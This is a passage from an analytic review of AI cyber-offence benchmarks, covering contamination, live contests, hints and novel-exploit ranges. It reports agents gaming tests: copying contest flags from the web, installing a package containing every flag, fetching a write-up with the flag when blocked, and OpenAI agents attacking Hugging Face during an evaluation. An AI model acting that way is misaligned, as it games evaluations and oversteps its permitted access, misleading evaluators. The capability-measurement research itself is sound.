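| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the later bugs. GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.5% of the time when given only the source code, and this rate was the same for bugs disclosed after its cutoff. This is good evidence that memorised solutions did not account for most of these models' successes.

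This result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. GPT-4.1's success rate was more than 40% lower on the later bugs, but that group had only eight successes, so the drop could be due to chance. The result also comes from models that triggered few of the bugs. It may not hold for the 2026 models that trigger more than 80% of them, because more material about the benchmark was public by the time those models were trained.

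In a comparison like this, a model that has memorised nothing will do worse on the later bugs if they are harder, and so appear contaminated. If they are easier, a contaminated model may do equally well on both groups and appear clean. The groups in CyberGym were also collected differently. The bugs from ARVO go up to July 2024, and Wang and colleagues gathered 139 more recent ones themselves.

o4-mini did no worse on its later group of bugs than on its earlier one. That later group is the same size as GPT-4.1's and probably contains the same bugs, so GPT-4.1's later bugs probably weren't much harder in general. But o4-mini triggered only four of the later bugs, far too few to be sure.

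The two explanations are harder to separate in other benchmarks. KEX-bench has only three CVEs from after the models' cutoffs, and Jang and colleagues declined to calculate a before-and-after rate because the three differ in platform and difficulty. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of the stages of a network attack, groups later CVEs with undisclosed flaws and weaknesses that have no CVE. That makes the group larger, but a difference in performance could then come from the kind of weakness instead of its date.

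Wang and colleagues describe an ExploitGym case in which GPT-5.4 received an input for a V8 bug that Google's automated testing had reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. The input caused no memory error in the ordinary version of V8, but the model found a way to exploit the bug and achieved full code execution with the defences off. This success shows that GPT-5.4 could build such an exploit without having seen a solution in training, but not how much recall of training data contributed to its other 53 successes.

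### Old contests against live ones

The gap between old and new tasks is much larger for contest problems. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 problems from NYU CTF Bench, dating from 2017 to 2023. They also entered the models in five live contests in 2025, when no solutions were public. Each model worked with two agent programs and had up to three attempts per problem. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old problems and 6.3% in the live contests, and all six combinations of model and agent did worse in the live contests.

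The live problems may have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the contests using ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks such events, and found their difficulty broadly similar. But these ratings apply to whole contests. The agents solved only a small minority of the problems, presumably the easiest, so the number of easy problems matters more than the average difficulty. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

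Still, contamination is a more plausible explanation here than in CyberGym. Contest players routinely publish write-ups, sometimes with the flag, whereas a bug found by automated testing may have no public explanation beyond its patch. The three models ranked in the same order on the old and live problems, so the old benchmark was still usable for comparing them with each other, even if it exaggerated what they could do.

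### Tests for memorised solutions

Lee and colleagues also told the models to rely on reasoning alone and not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the problem. Across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the drop to contamination, but the evidence for this is weak because a model can't reliably set aside what it has learned, and one that tries may also avoid using ordinary security knowledge. The difference of 14 successes could also be partly due to chance.

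A more direct test is to ask a model for the answer without giving it the material needed to work it out. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes such a test for a related task, deciding whether a security scanner's warnings are false alarms. Three models were shown only the name of each test case and asked whether its code was vulnerable. They were right between 49.8% and 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. A search of 15,636 transcripts found no model claiming to have seen the cases before. The researchers also tested an agent on code whose flaws and fixes came 10 to 12 months after its model's training cutoff, and it still performed very well.

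These null results are convincing for that benchmark, but they don't extend easily to exploits. A model may have learned a technique from a write-up without linking it to the name of a test case, and its output need not show where the technique came from.

Transcripts can also show whether an agent attacked the target before it had the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,056 flags that six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, recovered from 240 contest problems. About 73% came from an attack visible in the transcript. Human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out another 11% by reasoning. Seventeen flags (1.6%) came from memory or from looking up a solution.

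Far more often, the flag was exposed somewhere in the test environment, so the agent could read it without an attack, which accounted for 151 flags. In these benchmarks, badly built tasks inflated scores much more than recalled or copied flags did.

The 1.6% is a minimum for the influence of public material, because it covers only cases where the agent got the flag itself from that material. If a model remembers a write-up and carries out the attack it describes, Milner and colleagues count the result as a genuine solve. The human time would also overstate the difficulty of that solve, since the model didn't have to work out the attack.

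Lee and Brumley saw this kind of recall in ExploitBench. The models drew on general techniques for building exploits, much as a human specialist would, and did not appear to reproduce known exploits line by line. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every run. GPT-6 Astra switched to a V8 bug it remembered, which is a clearer example of recall.

A model's score is less suspect if the model recalled a technique than if it recalled the solution. Professionals also use techniques they learned from other people's exploits, so the hours they need for a task already reflect that knowledge.

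### Looking up answers during the test

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of lookup by giving one of their agents a web search tool and telling it to search first. Its success rate on the old contest problems rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Their logs contained 71 cases of what they call cheating. The agent copied the flag from an external source in 63 of these and used a published write-up in the other eight. In one case, it installed a benchmark software package that contained the flag for every problem.

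If the agents with and without web search ran on the same three models, the one with search solved about 62 more problems. Copied answers could account for nearly all of that gain, although the agent might have solved some of those problems anyway. The gain is therefore weak evidence of whether search made the agent better at hacking.

Agents that aren't told to search seem to do this much less often. Milner and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target of a Cybench problem. It went to the contest organisers' public files instead and found a write-up that included the flag. The model could not have solved the problem as intended, so it passed because of a fault in the test as well as because the answer was public.

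*MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in mobile apps, also reports few lookups. Agents looked up a security advisory in 4 of 124 successful runs, all involving the same Android app. Ten of the runs had no transcript, so the number could be slightly higher. The audit found no successful use of public sources in successful runs where the agent had only the compiled app and no source code. The audit could not detect anything the models remembered from training.

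OpenAI has confirmed that its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during an ExploitGym evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answer keys.

### Precautions and what they cost

Testers can stop an agent from looking up answers by restricting its internet access. KEX-bench disables web search. ExploitGym allows agents to install standard software packages and download the tools needed to build V8, but blocks other external sites. Even a short list of permitted sites can let answers through, as the benchmark package in CTFusion shows. ExploitGym avoids that particular problem because it generates fresh flags.

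Blocking internet access makes the test less realistic. Lee and colleagues point out that human contestants normally start by searching for relevant techniques, so an agent that can't search may look less capable than it would be in use. Blocking access also doesn't stop the model from using solutions it has already memorised.

Many benchmarks change details of the target on every run so that an old solution won't work. KEX-bench selects new target values, and when Jang and colleagues replayed six earlier solutions after a restart, all six failed. This prevents an agent from submitting a memorised solution unchanged, but the agent can still remember how the exploit works and adapt it.

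ExploitGym's AI judges are also supposed to reject exploits that reproduce known public ones. Wang and colleagues say that complete solutions to the tasks are not widely available, which limits copying. But some of the Linux kernel tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries include full exploits and detailed write-ups. Results on these tasks depend heavily on whether the judges recognise a public exploit that a model has modified.

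Testers can also alter the vulnerable program. *AgentXploit* (2026), a system that searches for flaws in AI agents' software, includes a test on code with its comments, original names and file paths removed but its vulnerability intact. A model that relied on recognising the code should do worse on the altered version. But a model with no memory of the code might also do worse, because the names and comments helped to explain the program. A lower score can therefore reflect a harder task rather than contamination, as it can in comparisons before and after a cutoff.

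Recent vulnerabilities avoid some of these problems, but there are fewer of them, and OpenAI's newer V8 test has about half as many bugs as the original. Recent tasks also become outdated quickly, because a bug disclosed after one model's training cutoff may be in the next model's training data. Publishing results can speed this up. Lee and Brumley put the transcripts of the publicly available models online, which lets outsiders check the scores but may also give later models successful solutions to learn from.

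Live contests provide a steady supply of new problems and new human solve times. But once a contest ends, testers can't repeat the experiment under the same conditions, and Lee and colleagues could not run enough repetitions to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Models released in different months also face different problems, so testers need a common measure of difficulty to compare the models' scores. CTFusion's software works only with contests on the CTFd platform, which hosted 45 of the 192 online contests held from January to August 2025.

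Writing new challenges gives testers more control. Google DeepMind created 50 for its evaluation of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A new challenge has no public solution or contest results, so someone has to time experts on it or rate its difficulty. It may also contain a familiar type of flaw, in which case the model can still benefit from write-ups of similar problems.

New challenges stay uncontaminated for longer if testers keep them private, as Irregular does, but then outsiders can't check the difficulty ratings. Lee and colleagues recommend relying mainly on live tests and using older public benchmarks as secondary evidence.

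### Attackers can use public code too

A good argument against removing all public material from a test is that attackers can read patches, search for write-ups and reuse techniques from public exploit code, as some did with React2Shell. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about CyberGym's easiest setting, in which the agent receives the patch. Attackers routinely study patches to work out how to attack systems that haven't installed them.

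From this point of view, an agent that finds public exploit code and adapts it to a new target has shown a dangerous ability, even if it invented nothing. If the attack works, a company with unpatched servers has little reason to care where the code came from. Testers who block internet access and reject known exploits may underestimate the risk to such a company.

The argument doesn't apply to benchmark answers, because an attacker can't download the secret data on a victim's server the way an agent can download a contest flag. The 63 copied flags in CTFusion show no ability to attack anything, and testers should exclude them whatever they are trying to measure. The eight cases involving write-ups are harder to classify, because an attacker might find a similar guide to a real vulnerability.

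Public code also makes it harder to judge how much danger the model adds. If a reliable exploit is already in Metasploit, a skilled attacker can use it without AI, so a model that reproduces it helps them little. A novice might gain more, especially if the public code needs changes before it works on the target. The high failure rate in KEX-bench suggests that these changes can be difficult, at least for kernel exploits.

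Whether to include public material therefore depends on the claim being tested. A test of the risk from known vulnerabilities is more realistic with public code and internet access, and the human time used for comparison should come from a professional with the same access. The same test overstates a model's ability to develop original exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31 KEX-bench tasks with a public proof of concept, which better indicates what an attacker could do with one. The 15 it solved without one more closely reflect its own ability to write exploits, but even those may include some that it remembered.

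## How well known-vulnerability tasks predict novel exploitation

ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score, tests models on flaws that people had already found and fixed. Governments and companies worry more about unreported flaws, but testers use known ones as a substitute because they can check the answers. This works only if models that score higher on known flaws also find and exploit more unknown ones.

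Measuring how well known-vulnerability tasks predict novel exploitation would require giving many models both kinds of task, with the same time and tools, and counting successes out of a fixed number of targets. AISI, Irregular and a team at Stanford have all published relevant results, but each compared only a few models or agents, and none calculated how closely the two kinds of score agree. Nobody can work out from their results how many unknown flaws a model that scores 80% on CyberGym would find.

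"Novel" can also mean different things. Some testers use an old flaw but withhold its description. Others build a network without planning a way in, so they haven't foreseen any route that succeeds. A flaw that nobody has discovered is the hardest to test, since nobody can put it in a benchmark without knowing about it.

### The same flaws without the description

The simplest experiment is to run the same task with and without a description of the vulnerability. Fang and colleagues did this in *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). As Marchand and colleagues note, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities when given the descriptions. Without them, it exploited 7%. The result is now of historical interest only, but it suggested that an agent could be good at exploiting a known flaw and very poor at finding one.

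In CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 40 web vulnerabilities. Their results and conclusion give the best success rates as 13% without a description and 25% with one, but their introduction gives 13% as the rate with a description. Marchand and colleagues cite the benchmark's rates as 10% without a description and 13% with one. Zhu and colleagues probably updated the results without updating the introduction, and the 10% may come from another version. For the original tests, which used GPT-4o and allowed five attempts per task, 13% and 25% are the safer figures to quote.

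Even this pair doesn't isolate the effect of the description. Each number is the best score by any agent in that condition, and the two probably belong to different agents. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that it had sometimes exploited an easier flaw than the listed one. In a payroll application, for example, it got in through the login page, which is easier to find than the page with the listed vulnerability. CVE-Bench counted any of eight kinds of damage as a success, whichever flaw the agent used.

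Another agent, T-Agent, owed much of its success to a standard tool that automatically finds and exploits one common type of database flaw. Database access made up 68% of its successes without a description and 30% with one. Successes that rely on the tool are useful to an attacker, but they are weak evidence about whether the model could find a flaw the tool doesn't cover.

The graders were also too lenient. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes a check that agents could pass without attacking the application. Correcting it affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%. Correcting another check, on database attacks, affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. The team also fixed two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success, and closed a shortcut in the payroll task that let agents open the administrator's page without a password.

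The corrections show that some of the original successes were false, so the gap between 13% and 25% is less certain than it looks. The 10% and 32.5% figures must describe either the affected tasks alone or a relative decline, so they shouldn't be subtracted from the original scores. Three tasks are only 7.5% of the benchmark and nine are 22.5%, so correcting them can't have lowered an overall score by 10 or 32.5 percentage points.

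### A hint that helped one model and not the other

SandboxEscapeBench's hint experiment, which revealed the weakness to the agent, allows a cleaner comparison because each model served as its own control.

Without hints, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had overall success rates of 50% and 49%. Hints made both faster at first, which suggests that finding the weakness had slowed them early in an attempt. Beyond about 100,000 tokens, only Opus 4.5 still benefited much from hints, which roughly doubled its success rate on the hard tasks.

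The hinted results poorly predicted how the two models compared when they had to find the weakness themselves. An evaluator who saw only those results would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was clearly the better hacker.

Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learned useful things about its environment while exploring without a hint, and that a hint may have narrowed its search too soon. More simply, GPT-5 may already have been finding most of the weaknesses but failing to exploit them, so a hint would not help much. Either way, the size of the benefit depends on the model, so no standard discount converts a score with descriptions into a score without them. Two models and 18 tasks are too few to say how common such differences are.

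Withholding a vulnerability's description doesn't make the vulnerability new. The model may remember the flaw from its training data. Even if it doesn't, the tester has already done part of the search by choosing a program that contains an exploitable flaw and installing the vulnerable version. An agent in CVE-Bench's "zero-day" condition can safely assume that there is an exploitable flaw to find if it keeps looking. A researcher looking for an unknown flaw may spend months on a program that has none, or none worth exploiting.

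SandboxEscapeBench uses only documented types of weakness, so success without a hint is evidence that a model can recognise a familiar type of weakness in an unfamiliar place. This skill accounts for a large part of real attacks, but not all of them.

### Looking for flaws nobody has listed

A few benchmarks try to go beyond known vulnerabilities. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long software security tasks, cites *ZeroDayBench* by Lau, Sloot and colleagues (2026), which evaluates agents on unseen vulnerabilities. *ZeroDayBench*'s stated purpose is cyberdefence. A good score would show that a model can deal with flaws it has not seen before, but it would be only indirect evidence about attacks, because a defender doesn't need a working exploit.

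Marchand and colleagues report that agents tested on CyberGym had a success rate of about 20% on the benchmark's known bugs and also found 34 previously unknown flaws. This is good evidence that reproducing known bugs and finding new ones require overlapping skills. But CyberGym tasks only require agents to trigger bugs, so the 34 findings don't show that agents can exploit new flaws.

A count of new flaws also can't be compared directly with a success rate, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws the programs contained. Finding 34 would be 68% of the total if there were 50, but less than 1% if there were 5,000. Researchers can still use raw counts to rank models that searched the same programs with the same budget, but not to compare results between studies that searched different software.

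### AISI's earlier cyber ranges

AISI avoids part of this problem by building whole networks and setting one goal. Its earlier ranges still resembled known-vulnerability tasks, because AISI had experts arrange the weaknesses into a sequence that led to the goal. The agent also started with access to the network, and somebody had already tested the route it had to find.

The Last Ones is a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

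Both models had succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, yet they failed many attempts at a long attack made of planted weaknesses. Some of the difficulty of a real intrusion comes from planning and endurance, regardless of whether the flaws are new. With ten attempts each, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access. The ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

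### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The corporate, management and research systems were separate, and the protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and security software on individual machines. The models received only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

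| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The run counts come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The title refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Measured by success alone, Zero Energy is already saturated for the two newest models, but GPT-6.2 Astra needs little more than a third of the time and money that the other model does.

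AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." His staff overestimated how long it would last even though they had access to extensive data on how models performed against known flaws and planted routes. One wrong forecast doesn't show that the earlier scores were useless, but it is a reason not to use them to predict how soon models will beat a harder test.

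Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company with similar protections. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. No person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also switched off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and ran entirely on its own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services, so the result may not carry over to them even if their security is weaker.

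The models also started with more access than AISI intended, because a mistake in the network's configuration let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have completed the whole attack as designed. The mistake probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, though, assuming GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

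It is less clear how new the flaws were. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can "discover and exploit an attack path" that nobody planted, but a new path can consist of old flaws. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so vendors may already have fixed and disclosed some of the remaining weaknesses.

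But there is good evidence that the models did more than recognise familiar weaknesses. AISI says they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. So Zero Energy is strong evidence of original work on an unplanned route, but weaker evidence of finding previously unknown vulnerabilities.

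### Real products with no planted flaw

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests agents on off-the-shelf products, where success may require finding a flaw the vendor doesn't know about. Unlike a simple count of discoveries, the suite has a fixed number of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for two models on these tasks and on two suites with more clearly defined challenges.

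| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 85% of the separate vulnerability tasks but only 15% of the challenges on real products, so using the first score as an estimate would have greatly overestimated its success against real software. The separate tasks did correctly rank GPT-6 Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost any test would have done so because Astra is a newer and generally stronger model from the same company.

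The gap between the FrontierCyber challenges and the separate tasks reflects the effects of both realistic targets and novelty. Some FrontierCyber challenges can be solved by exploiting a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration, and the separate tasks are Irregular's own exercises, not a sample of published CVEs.

Irregular also predicted how hard each FrontierCyber challenge would be, but its ratings mostly did not match the models' solve rates. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "easy" challenges, 15% of the "medium" ones and 17% of the "hard" ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Only the highest rating, "elite", fit the results, as neither model solved any of those challenges.

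Without a known solution to study, a specialist has to guess a challenge's difficulty from the product, and a well-protected product may contain an easy mistake. These results suggest that expert ratings are much less useful for such challenges, where a measure of novel ability is most needed. The evidence is limited to two models, but neither did better on the medium challenges than on the hard ones.

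### What the models found in 2026

AI found a new vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program, as early as 2024. The 2026 findings go further because they include working exploits.

In the FrontierCyber tests, GPT-6 Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database system and built an exploit that ran code on the server. The flaw affected several versions, including the latest. The model found another in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them.

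The exploit worked in a browser whose content sandbox Irregular had disabled. A real attacker would also have needed a way out of that sandbox. The discovery does count as a "browser zero-day", but it doesn't mean the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

OpenAI reports that, in assessments led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system that together let an ordinary user gain full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability, which requires a model to work without a person guiding each step.

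Irregular is more cautious, writing that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have given the model better tools or chosen more promising targets. OpenAI's account is convincing evidence that Astra *can* do such work, but it can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds, because OpenAI doesn't say how many products the experts tried before these successes.

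On OpenAI's newer V8 benchmark, a test of known vulnerabilities, Astra also discovered two unknown ones and used them in an exploit. Testers who want to measure work on known bugs can treat this as an error in the task, but it is one of the test's most relevant results for predicting novel ability, and a simple percentage would not show it.

The number of AI-assisted discoveries in public records is growing too, but it doesn't help much with prediction. VulnCheck's count, for example, includes flaws that people found with some help from AI, and it depends on how many people were searching and how much they spent, as well as on what the models could do.

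### Agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university computer science network that was in use and had about 8,000 machines. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted the first ten hours of work by ARTEMIS, their own agent program.

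Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and severity. The best human scored 111.4. One version of ARTEMIS, which used a mixture of models, came second with 95.2 and beat the other nine professionals. Nine of its 11 submissions were valid. A second version, running on GPT-5, scored 53.2, and six of its 11 submissions were valid.

The professionals got in through outdated servers, default passwords and similar weaknesses. The university hadn't known about these problems, but they were already familiar in the security field, so most of this was not novel exploitation in the strict sense. Because such weaknesses are typical of real break-ins, the study is a good test of whether contest scores predict practical attacks, though a poor one for zero-days.

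Lin and colleagues also list Cybench results for three of the combinations they tried on the live network.

| Agent program and model | Cybench | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

The first two combinations used the same model and did almost equally well on Cybench, but on the live network ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent, the program that came with Cybench. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS could keep notes, delegate work to other agents and continue for the full time. Contest problems are too short and too clearly defined to show how much those features matter.

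The two models also changed order. With CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 11 points on Cybench but did slightly worse on the live network. The difference on the network is small, and without a repeat run it is unclear how much of it was luck. Still, the result shows that a benchmark lead of that size does not guarantee the same order in practice.

To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws that people found, Lin and colleagues chose four of those flaws and gave the GPT-5 version of the agent hints at five levels of detail. It found every flaw at least once. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, but succeeded in only one of the eight trials with the two vaguest levels. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent had more trouble recognising a vulnerability than exploiting it. This is consistent with how hints affected Claude Opus 4.5 in containers, although each ARTEMIS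 trial was a single run of at most two hours.

Other failures came simply from the tools used to reach the target. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control system that had to be operated through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which worked from a command line, found minor problems in the same system and moved on. On another machine, the professionals gave up because their browsers would not load an outdated web page, while both versions of ARTEMIS got through. Most hacking benchmarks give the agent a command line and a target that works with it, so they would not have predicted either result.

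The live network was realistic, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. Professional tests also tend to last one or two weeks, so ten hours may have favoured agents, which can investigate several machines at once. The best human had studied the network from outside before the timed period began. The rankings fairly describe what happened in this study, but they could easily change in another.

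### Whether known-flaw scores are too high or too low

Success rates on known vulnerabilities probably overstate a model's ability to exploit new ones. Testers choose flaws that someone has already reproduced, and they often tell the agent where to look. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, yet it solved 15% of FrontierCyber and never got into Zero Energy. Memorised exploits may explain part of the gap, but a model with no memory of the old flaws would still benefit from not having to find them.

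Known-vulnerability tasks can underestimate a model's ability to exploit novel flaws, because an attacker can use any flaw that works, as AutoGPT did in CVE-Bench and GPT-5.5 did in many ExploitGym tasks. A model that fails on a difficult known bug may find an easier unknown one in the same product, particularly if few people have examined the code.

Benchmarks also stop runs early, so they can't measure abilities that appear only after hours of work, however well the tasks are chosen. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in AISI's narrow suite. AISI points out that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve even the Zero Energy results, so these may also be too low.

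These arguments apply to different targets, so they don't cancel out. A score on known flaws is likely to overestimate a model's ability to break into one well-protected product, but it could underestimate the model's ability to find some way into a large network with ordinary mistakes. The ARTEMIS agent with GPT-5 solved fewer than half of the Cybench problems, but it outscored five of the ten professionals on the university's network.

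Known-vulnerability tasks can also understate how much a new model has improved. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the ExploitGym score rose by about two-fifths. The number of FrontierCyber challenges solved rose two and a half times, and on Zero Energy the result went from no successes to success in every completed run. ExploitBench could not have shown an increase that large because GPT-5.6 Sol already scored too close to the maximum.
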